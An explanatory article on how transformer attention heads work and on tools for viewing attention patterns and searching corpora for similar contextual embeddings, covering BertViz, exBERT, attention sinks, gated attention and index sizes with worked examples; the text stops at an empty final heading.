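# Tools for viewing attention heads and finding similar contexts in transformer language models

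## What an attention head computes

An attention head carries information between positions in a text. Several heads work in parallel in each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies most current language models. For every input, a head produces a table of numbers showing how heavily each position draws on each other position, which a person can inspect directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and observed that many of its heads appeared to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentences. A line of interactive tools grew out of that observation.

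### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary with tens of thousands of entries. Any picture of attention shows these tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and longer ones are split into several. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for surveying heads across whole datasets, mentions a tokeniser that splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776".

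The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In the base model of 2017, this vector had 512 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, and a feed-forward part, also called an MLP. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) says that the feed-forward part processes information within one position, while the attention part moves information between positions. Without attention, the model's computation at one token could not depend on any other token.

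Neither part throws away the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth, the stream at a position is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added there. A layer reads from the stream through a matrix multiplication and writes back by addition. (This is a little too clean. Models also rescale the vector at each layer, a step called layer normalisation. The 2017 design rescales after each addition, and a common later design rescales before each read.)

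Since attention keeps bringing in material from elsewhere, the stream at a position soon holds more than the identity of its token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, have a good pair of sentences for this:

- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired.
- The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide.

"It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. Older word vectors gave "it" the same numbers in both. A transformer instead builds a contextual embedding, a vector that represents the token at a given layer and depends on the surrounding text. Each layer has its own version, so "the embedding of this word" is ambiguous unless you name the layer.

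### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has three weight matrices, fixed after training, and multiplies each stream vector by all three:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The results are the query, the key and the value. The query represents position $i$ when it attends to positions, and the key represents it as a candidate to be attended to. The value is what position $i$ passes on to positions that attend to it. All three are much shorter than the stream vector. "Attention Is All You Need" used 64 entries for each of them and 512 for the stream vector.

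The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$. It takes their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up) and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. This gives the attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Scores can be any size and either sign. A function called the softmax turns them into positive shares that sum to one, the attention weights:

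$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every position that $i$ may attend to. The literature uses the term "attention score" loosely. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) uses it for the softmax output.

Next, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, stretches the result back to the length of the stream:

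$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The vector $h_i$ is the head's contribution to the residual stream at position $i$. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues pack the queries, keys and values into matrices and write everything before the output projection in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, suppose a text has three tokens and the head is computing its output at the third. Keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0).

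| Token attended to | Dot product | Attention score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335), which is mostly the first token's value plus smaller amounts of the other two.

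Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ makes the weights much less lopsided. Without it, the scores would have been 4, 2 and 0 and the weights 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The effect grows with the length of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if query and key entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries a typical dot product is around 8 in size. They suspected that such large values push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls.

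The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The weights also sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.422, although its key and score have not changed. A low weight in a picture of attention can therefore mean either that the token matched the query badly or that another token matched it better.

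The head repeats this calculation at every position to produce the attention pattern. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) describes the pattern as an N × N matrix for an input of N tokens, where each row holds the attention from one token and each column holds the attention to one token. Each row sums to one, but column sums vary and can far exceed one when many tokens attend strongly to the same token.

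The dot product itself does not depend on word order, so the model needs another source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's starting vector. The models Elhage and colleagues studied include position information only when they compute queries and keys.

A layer runs many heads at once, each with its own matrices. BERT-base, a widely studied model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, hence 144 attention patterns for each input, and Vig counts 384 for the larger BERT. The original paper describes the end of the attention part as joining the heads' result vectors end to end and multiplying by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs:

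$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

The first form runs faster on hardware. The second lets a researcher study heads one at a time, because each head in a layer then makes a separate addition to the residual stream.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The four matrices of a head only ever act in pairs. Substitute the definitions of query and key into the score, and the definition of the value into the output, and two products appear:

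$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues base their account of heads on this split. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. The attention pattern comes from the QK circuit alone. In the three-token example, doubling every entry of $W_V$ doubles the head's output but leaves the attention weights at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the change isn't visible in the pattern.

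Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model that has only attention layers, and leaving layer normalisation aside, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity was in computing the attention patterns. Models in real use also have feed-forward layers, which are not linear, so for them the argument applies to the heads but not to the model as a whole.

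The split also limits what a head can do. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete phrases by attending back to an earlier word. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". The head's output then depends only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in either case. The researchers call these mistakes bugs and saw them often.

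The amount of information a head can carry is also limited. Its OV product has as many rows and columns as the stream has entries, but everything passes through the shorter value vector, which has 64 entries in the original design, compared with the stream's 512. A head therefore reads only part of what the stream holds at the attended position. Above the first layer, the stream at that position may also contain a good deal about other tokens. When a pattern has a weight of 0.665 on the word "road", the head is reading from the vector stored at "road", and the part it reads may have little to do with roads.

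### Attending in both directions, or only backwards

The original transformer had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, while GPT-2 and its successors keep only the decoder. Their heads differ in which positions they can attend to because the models learn to do different tasks.

A GPT-style model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a training text at once. If the position holding "because" could attend to the following "it", the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. The decoder prevents this with a mask that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. If the third token in the worked example came after the attending position, only the scores 2 and 1 would count, and the weights would be 0.731 and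 0.269.

BERT, by contrast, is trained to predict randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced by a special mask token. Because the input no longer contains the answer, BERT's heads may attend to all the tokens on both sides. In Vig's version of the attention formula, the list of keys stops at position $i$ for GPT-2 and at the end of the input for BERT. A GPT-2 pattern therefore appears on screen as a triangle, with the first token attending only to itself at a weight of 1, while a BERT pattern can fill the whole square, including rows and columns for the special tokens that BERT places at the start and end of every input.

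The direction of attention also changes what a contextual embedding can contain. The two chicken sentences are identical until "tired" and "wide", which come after "it". A GPT-style model therefore produces the same vector at "it" in both sentences, at every layer. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this vector might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. BERT can produce a different vector at "it" in each sentence because it can attend to the later words from the first layer.

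### Comparing two embeddings

Attention compares positions inside one text. Comparing a word in one text with a word in another takes a different measure, and the usual choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The vectors $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$ have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. It ignores length, so doubling $b$ to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. An attention score does not divide by the vectors' lengths, so a key can have a large score partly because it is long.

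The tools help a user answer two questions. The first is which tokens a head attends to from a given position, which a row of its attention pattern shows. The second is which other texts the model represents similarly. To answer it, a tool takes the contextual embedding of a chosen token and finds the stored embeddings with the highest cosine similarity to it, as exBERT does over an annotated corpus.

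## Viewing attention on a single input

For a sentence of nine tokens, each of BERT-base's 144 heads produces 81 attention weights, for a total of 11,664. If each weight is drawn as a line, that is too many to read on a screen at once, so viewing tools differ mostly in which weights they let the user hide.

### BertViz's three views

BertViz, an open-source tool Vig presented in 2019, shows attention at three levels of detail. One of these, the head view, prints the sentence twice, in two columns. Lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. The user picks a layer and one or more of its heads, and can select a token to show only the lines that start there. BERT can take two sentences at once, so BertViz also has a filter that shows only the lines from one sentence to the other.

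The model view is a grid of thumbnails with one row per layer and one column per head. The thumbnails are too small to show the tokens, but they do show the shape of each attention pattern. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The heads of interest for this task are those that link the two sentences, and their cross-hatched shape makes them easy to spot in the grid. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it.

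The neuron view shows how attention weights are calculated. For a selected token, it displays the query, every key, the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key, the dot products and the softmax. In the three-token example, the query was (1, 1, 1, 1) and the third key was (1, −1, 0, 0). The attention pattern shows only that the third token got a weight of 0.090. The neuron view would also show that the entry-by-entry products were 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the second cancelled the first.

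In the head view, one GPT-2 head seemed to spread its attention roughly evenly over the earlier words. Vig examined it in the neuron view and found that the weights fell off with distance. The query vectors were nearly identical at every token except the first, so the weights depended little on the words themselves, and a few vector entries accounted for most of the decline. This is a good hypothesis about the head, but one short input isn't enough to establish it.

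None of the three views displays the value vectors; Vig listed adding them as future work. BertViz therefore shows the result of the QK circuit but nothing about the OV circuit.

### exBERT's attention view

BertViz partly inspired exBERT, which has a similar layout of two columns of the same tokens joined by curves. Hovering over a token hides the other tokens' curves and opens a box with the model's top predictions at that position. Clicking freezes the view. Two blue grids beside the columns break attention down by head, with attention out of each token on the left and attention into each token on the right.

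The user can also add up the attention from several heads in a layer. Hoover and colleagues write 4-[1,3,9] for the combined attention of heads 1, 3 and 9 in layer 4. Summing makes the picture simpler but loses information. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on "girl" and 0.1 on "pub", and another does the reverse. Their average is 0.5 on each word, the same as for two heads that each split their attention evenly. The blue grids preserve this difference because they show each head separately.

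For BERT-style models, exBERT lets the user replace a token with the mask token and see what changes. Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city." In the first layer, the masked position attended mostly to itself. In head 3 of layer 5, it attended to the "to" just before it, which would be a clue that the missing word is a verb.

Newer viewers cover more of the model and average over heads to save space. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) draws the flow of information between layers as bands of varying width. The bands use the average attention of all heads in a layer, so the view doesn't show individual heads. Even with this averaging, the paper's example shows only the last five layers, and the tool offers a filter that keeps only the few largest contributions.

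### Patterns to look for

Some patterns are easy to recognise. A previous-token head appears as a set of parallel lines, each going up by one token, or as a diagonal stripe if the tool uses a grid. A head that attends to a delimiter, such as a full stop or BERT's separator token, appears as a fan of lines that all end at that delimiter. Syntactic heads are harder to spot because their lines depend on the grammar of the sentence. For example, a line may run from a preposition to its object or from a verb to its auxiliary.

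Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues catalogued such heads in BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), which guided much of the work on exBERT. According to Hoover and colleagues, the 2019 study found individual heads that pick out particular grammatical relations with high accuracy. Using exBERT, Hoover and colleagues found a layer 7 head that links prepositions to their objects. In another example, a layer 5 head linked both "she" and "her" to "Kim".

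A head's attention on a single sentence often fits more than one of these descriptions. In "she ate apples", a line from "apples" to "ate" could come from a previous-token head or from a head that links objects to verbs. "She ate the ripe apples" distinguishes the two, because a previous-token head would attend from "apples" to "ripe" instead of "ate". Trying a few sentences like this takes a minute and rules out many wrong interpretations.

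### Attention sinks

In many heads, nearly every line ends at the first token, whatever that token is. This pattern is the most common and the least informative. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, meaning that it receives a lot of attention but contributes little content. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured almost 80% of attention on the start-of-text token for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. Before the term "attention sink" was in use, Vig called the pattern "null attention" in 2019, and Clark and colleagues described special tokens in BERT as a kind of no-operation.

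Part of the reason is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, even when no token in the text is relevant to what the head does. Putting the weight on a token with a very short value vector solves the problem, because the weighted vector is still tiny. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the example.

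*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this intuition for a made-up task with the same structure. Each sequence contains one trigger token, where the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put almost all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, can solve the task exactly without a sink. The proof covers only this kind of task, but the apostrophe head suggests that real heads do something similar.

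Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the model as a whole by limiting how much information attention mixes between positions. Too much mixing would make the vectors at those positions hard to tell apart. In their test on Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word of a prompt (such as "greatest" to "best") spread much further when they removed the start token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a somewhat different account, in which sinks let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Both accounts could be right, and in both a sink reduces how much a head takes in from other positions.

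*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how the sink forms in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Across 300 passages of 40 tokens, tokens in the second half of each passage gave the first position an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to every query, and the key at the first position lines up with that vector, so the first position gets a high score whatever the query's own word is. Setting the constant vector to zero cut the average weight to 0.251, and giving the first token the second token's position vector cut it to 0.017. Erasing the first token's identity barely changed the weight (0.561), so GPT-2 heads attend to the first position and not to a particular word. Many models without the constant vector also have sinks, so their sinks must form differently.

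A sink may also carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of head with the same striped pattern. In one kind, the sink's value vector is less than a fifth of the usual length, and the head adds almost nothing. In the other, the value vector has normal length, and the head sends the same content to every position. The two kinds can't be distinguished by their attention weights alone. It is not known whether the same split is common in language models, but comparing the length of the sink's value vector with the lengths of the others is an easy way to check.

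### Designs that reduce sinks

If sinks are a way to switch a head off, then giving the model another way to do so should make them unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number or set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better.

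Sun and colleagues then varied the gate and other design choices in 7-billion-parameter language models that they trained from scratch. Their sink ratio measures how many heads concentrate on a sink, so it differs from Qiu's percentage. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Design | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, head size 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
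| Separate gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One gate shared by all heads, computed from the current vector | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Separate gate for each head, fixed after training | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Head size 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Most of the sinks remain with the fixed gate, which can turn a head down permanently but can't respond to the text. This fits the idea that a sink works as a switch that depends on the input. The last row supports Sun and colleagues' short-range account, since sinks mostly vanish when the model never has to learn to predict from short contexts.

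The attention weights in a gated head sum to one even when the gate is near zero, so a viewer draws a normal-looking pattern for a head that contributes almost nothing. A viewer for such models should show the gate's value next to the pattern.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a different off switch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which lets it attend to nothing. Call the number $b$:

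$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

With $b = 2$, the three-token example's weights drop from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.399, 0.147 and 0.054. They now sum to about 0.6, and no token receives the other 0.4. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that gpt-oss discards this share without scaling the remaining weights back up. A viewer that assumes each row sums to one would show these models' attention incorrectly.

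*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b still has ordinary sinks despite the extra term, more in some layers than in others. The suggested reason is that half of the layers can only attend within a window of 128 tokens, so they often can't attend to the first token.

### Hiding a sink

Sinks clutter the picture, so most viewers have an option to hide them. exBERT has a switch that removes the special tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. The viewer by Brunello and colleagues can hide the start token.

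Rescaling the remaining weights after hiding a sink can make a head's attention to other tokens look stronger than it is. Suppose the first token in the three-token example is a sink. Hiding it and dividing the other two weights by their sum, 0.335, gives 0.731 and 0.269. The second token's line becomes three times as thick, although nothing in the model has changed. The distortion is greater when the sink is stronger. Weights of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 become 0.75 and 0.25 once the sink is hidden, so a head that was almost inactive appears to attend strongly to the second token. At GPT-2's average weight of 0.563 on the first position, hiding that position and rescaling multiplies every other weight by about 2.3, and at a weight of 0.8 the factor is 5.

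The rescaled weights preserve the ratios between the visible tokens, so they show which of two visible words a head attends to more. They can't show how much either word matters to the head's output. Printing the share of attention on hidden tokens beside each row would fix most of the problem.

Hiding a token on screen is also different from deleting it from the input. When Barbero and colleagues deleted Gemma 7B's start token, the attention patterns became much smoother, because every layer computed new scores without its usual sink. Hiding the first token doesn't always hide the sink. Sun and colleagues describe full stops and line breaks that behave like first tokens. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the sink can move between passes in masked diffusion models, which are language models that fill in a text over several passes.

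### Memory, fast kernels and other kinds of layer

Attention patterns take up a lot of memory because they grow with the square of the text's length. Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 4,096 tokens, and store each weight in 2 bytes:

$$32 \times 32 \times 4096^2 \times 2 \approx 34.4 \text{ billion bytes}$$

That is about 34 GB for one input, more than twice the 14 GB that a 7-billion-parameter model's weights take up at the same precision. A GPT-style mask leaves almost half of each table empty, so storing only the filled entries could save almost half the space. At 131,072 tokens, the longest context gpt-oss supports, the same model would need about 35 terabytes. A 40-token sentence needs only about 3 MB, which is one reason these tools work best on single sentences.

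Models in everyday use don't store the tables. FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation that OpenAI also used for gpt-oss, computes attention in small blocks, adds each block's share to the head's output and then discards the block. It's designed to return the outputs, not the full table of weights, and PyTorch's built-in fused attention function also returns only the outputs. To get the weights, a viewer has to switch to a slower implementation that builds the whole table, or recompute the rows it needs from the queries and keys. Recomputing is often better because hovering over a token requires only that token's row from each head, which takes about 8 MB for all 1,024 heads in the example.

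Some layers have no softmax, and what a viewer can draw for them depends on their design. ReLU attention still produces a weight for each pair of positions, but the weights in a row can sum to anything, including zero, so the viewer should use a fixed scale and never rescale a row. Mamba-type layers carry a running summary forward through the text instead of comparing each token with every other, so they have no attention pattern to display.

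A viewer can show how the vector at each position changes from layer to layer. InTraVisTo does this for transformers by converting each vector into the token that the model would most likely predict from it. This doesn't require attention weights, so in principle it should also work for models with Mamba layers.

### The nurse and the doctor

Both Vig and Hoover's team used their tools to look for gender bias in GPT-2, using the occupations "doctor" and "nurse". Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". In the generated text, "She" referred to the nurse and "He" to the doctor. One head showed a matching difference, with "She" attending strongly to "nurse" and "He" attending more to "doctor".

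Hoover and colleagues compared GPT-2's predictions for two sentences that differed only in an occupation. They entered "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients" and hovered over "told" to see the predictions for the next word. GPT-2 gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. When they replaced "nurse" with "doctor", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%, yet the attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same for both sentences.

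The three-token example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first token is "nurse", with its value of (1, 0), and that "doctor" would produce the same key but a value of (−1, 0). Replacing "nurse" with "doctor" leaves the attention weights the same but changes the output from (0.755, 0.335) to (−0.575, 0.335), because the head copies a different value from the same position. GPT-2's earlier layers and feed-forward parts could also contribute to the change, and comparing the last three layers by eye can't separate these effects.

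## Searching a corpus for similar contexts

GPT-2's attention patterns looked the same for the nurse and the doctor, so the difference in its predictions probably came from the vectors that the heads were copying. A reader can't interpret a list of 768 numbers directly, but can read other sentences in which the model produced a similar list. Alongside its attention view, exBERT searches for such sentences in a reference corpus, a collection of text with grammatical labels.

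### Two earlier search tools

The idea is older than the transformer. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, described a search tool for recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a vector of hidden states as they go. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold. A hidden state (one entry of the vector) counts as "on" if it stays at or above the threshold for the whole phrase, and LSTMVis looks for other stretches of text that switch on the same states. If $S_1$ is the set of states for the marked phrase and $S_2$ the set for a candidate, the tool ranks candidates by the size of the overlap:

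$$|S_1 \cap S_2|$$

If two candidates share the same number of states with the marked phrase, the one with fewer extra states ranks higher. Suppose the marked phrase switches on states 2, 5 and 9. A candidate with 2, 5, 9 and 11 ranks above one with only 2 and 5, but below one with exactly 2, 5 and 9. The ranking does not depend on how far a state is above the threshold, whereas cosine similarity uses the size and sign of every entry.

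LSTMVis shows the top 50 matches and can colour each word by its part of speech. In a model trained on newspaper text, a search for "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, which began with different words. Strobelt and colleagues treated this as a clue that needed a separate test, so they computed the on-off pattern for every multi-word phrase in an annotated data set. When they plotted the patterns in two dimensions, noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups.

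*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to translation models and compared whole vectors instead of on-off sets. It stored a model's vectors for 50,000 training sentences and indexed them with Faiss, a library for fast similarity search. The tool retrieves the 20 stored vectors closest to each query.

Their main example is a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model's translation left out "dark". The neighbours of the German word "dunkel" (dark) were mostly other uses of that word, so the model seemed to have encoded it correctly. On the English side, the user moved the highlight in each neighbouring sentence one word to the right, to see the next word, and found "dark", "darker" and "darkness". Those vectors also supported the correct translation. The error most likely came from the last step, a search over candidate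 translations that kept too few options to reach "dark".

exBERT combines the grammatical labels of the first tool with the vector index of the second. The shift of one word to the right also survives in exBERT, as its standard way of summarising matches for GPT-style models.

### Preparing the corpus

Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so each model needs its own index, but all the indexes can be built from the same text. Hoover and colleagues used *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* for most of their BERT examples.

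exBERT first splits the corpus into sentences. A language-processing library called spaCy then gives each word three kinds of label:

- its part of speech, such as noun or verb
- its dependency, meaning its grammatical role in the sentence, such as direct object
- its entity type, if it belongs to a name of a person, place or organisation

These labels apply to words, but the model processes tokens. exBERT's open-source aligner, *spacyface*, gives each token the labels of the word it came from. One of its examples is a short speech by a character called the Count, who loves to count and ends with "Ah-hah-hah!" BERT's tokeniser keeps "Count" and "count" whole, and spaCy labels the first a proper noun and the second a verb. The tokeniser splits each "hah" into "ha" and "h", and both pieces inherit the label of the whole word. But spaCy labels the first "hah" as "other" and the second as a noun,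 although both are part of the same laugh. Such mistakes appear in exBERT's summaries because the model plays no part in the labelling.

The aligner also changes some of the text before it reaches the model. It replaces awkward contractions such as "ain't" with spaCy's standard form, and for GPT-2 it sometimes adds a space before a punctuation mark. As a result, GPT-2's vectors for closing punctuation may differ slightly, according to the library's documentation.

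Next, the model processes every sentence, and exBERT stores the contextual embedding of each token at every layer. exBERT leaves out the special tokens at the start and end of the input because they have no grammatical labels. Every match is therefore a piece of a real word or a punctuation mark.

exBERT builds a faiss index for cosine similarity. If every stored vector is first divided by its length, cosine similarity becomes a dot product, which computers calculate quickly.

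### Running a search

The user chooses a token and a layer, and exBERT compares the token's embedding with the stored embeddings from that layer. It lists the 50 closest tokens, each in its sentence, with the best match first. One histogram counts the labels of the matched tokens, and a second counts the labels of the tokens that the matches attend to most, which connects the search to the attention view. Coloured columns also show the labels of the words on either side of each match.

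The summary can only show properties that the labels cover. Hoover and colleagues ran into this limit with the layer 5 head that linked "she" and "her" to "Kim". Their corpus didn't label which noun each pronoun refers to, so they couldn't search for that pattern. But they could see that the head's matches linked pronouns to named entities and not to words such as "woman" or "mother".

For GPT-style models, exBERT counts the labels of the token after each match instead of the labels of the match itself. These models are trained to predict the next token, so the vector at a position has to contain information about what comes next. In a search from "the" in "She ate the", the nearest tokens would probably also be "the", and a histogram showing 50 determiners would give the user no new information. The words after those 50 tokens could show whether the model predicts a noun, an adjective or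 something more specific, such as a food.

Hoover and colleagues used this method to find a GPT-2 head in layer 5 that attends mostly to an earlier verb. In its matches, the following word was usually a direct object. Some heads in early layers seemed to recognise the "to" in phrases like "to escape", but their matches also included "to" as a preposition. These heads probably respond to the word "to" itself rather than its role in the sentence.

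### How much space the index needs

exBERT stores two vectors per token at each layer: the embedding, and a second vector for searching by head. In BERT-base, each has 768 entries. At 4 bytes per entry, the total for 12 layers is:

$$12 \times 2 \times 768 \times 4 = 73{,}728 \text{ bytes}$$

The vectors take up about 74 KB per token, or 74 GB for a corpus of a million tokens. *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* has roughly 40,000 words. If BERT splits it into 50,000 tokens, the vectors take up 3.7 GB, while the plain text takes up about 0.25 MB.

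The corpus files also contain attention weights. In a sentence of 20 tokens, each token has 20 weights in each of 144 heads, which adds about 12 KB per token. Splitting the corpus into sentences limits this size, because the number of weights per token grows with the length of the input. If the faiss index keeps a second full copy of the vectors, the total nearly doubles. Hoover and colleagues warn users in the exBERT documentation to expect many gigabytes.

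Searching a corpus takes much less memory than storing it, because a query uses only one layer and one kind of vector, about 3 GB for a million tokens. Comparing the query with all of these vectors takes 768 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second if the vectors are already in memory. exBERT loads the corpus only when someone first needs it, so the first search is slow.

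### Searching by head

Since an embedding mixes contributions from every layer so far, exBERT searches a different vector to find out what particular heads contributed. At each position, it takes the output $r^i$ of every head $i$ in a layer, before the output projection, and divides it by its length. It then joins the results end to end:

$$c = (\hat r^1, \hat r^2, \ldots, \hat r^n), \qquad \hat r^i = \frac{r^i}{\lVert r^i \rVert}$$

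This is the head-output vector. Hoover and colleagues called it a head embedding in 2019 and a context embedding in 2020. In BERT-base it has 768 entries, 64 from each of the 12 heads, which is the same number as the embedding has.

To search with a chosen set $H$ of $k$ heads, exBERT sets the entries of all the other heads in the query to zero. The stored vectors don't need to change, because anything multiplied by zero disappears from the dot product. Write $\hat u^i$ for the heads of the query $q$ and $\hat w^i$ for the heads of a stored vector $c$. The dot product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, so:

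$$q \cdot c = \sum_{i \in H} \hat u^i \cdot \hat w^i = \sum_{i \in H} \cos(u^i, w^i)$$

The query contains $k$ pieces of length one, so its own length is $\sqrt{k}$. The stored vector contains $n$ such pieces and has length $\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity that the index uses:

$$\cos(q, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}} \sum_{i \in H} \cos(u^i, w^i) = \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \times \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in H} \cos(u^i, w^i) \right)$$

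The part in brackets is the average cosine similarity over the chosen heads. The factor in front is the same for every stored token, so it doesn't affect the order of matches. exBERT therefore ranks matches by this average, and one index per layer works for all 4,095 ways of choosing heads from a layer of 12.

The factor does affect the scores. With one head selected out of 12, the factor is $\sqrt{1/12}$, so a perfect match scores only 0.289. With three heads, a perfect match scores 0.5. A score of 0.28 is therefore close to perfect for one head and mediocre for three. Dividing by the factor makes scores from different selections comparable.

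An average can also hide differences between heads. Suppose a user selects two heads, and one corpus token has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another has 0.5 and 0.5. Both tokens get an average of 0.5, although the first matches closely for one head and hardly at all for the other. Searching for each head separately would show the difference.

Dividing each output by its length stops one head from dominating. Without this step, a head whose outputs were ten times as long as another's at both positions would count 100 times as much in the dot product. But almost inactive heads then count as much as any other, because exBERT scales even the tiny output of a head that attends mostly to a sink token up to length one. Storing the original lengths, one extra number per head, would let a user leave such heads out.

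Head search also uses information that an attention pattern lacks. In the three-token example, replacing "nurse" with "doctor" left the attention pattern unchanged, but the head's two outputs have a cosine similarity of −0.59, so a head search would treat them as very different.

In BERT, head 0 of layer 2 attends to the following word, whatever it is. Hoover and colleagues used this head alone to search for matches to the word "of". All 50 matches attended to the next word, but they were also prepositions like "of", and the words they attended to tended to be possessives such as "his" and "her". The head's output therefore contained grammatical information that its diagonal attention pattern didn't show.

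### What BERT knows about a missing verb

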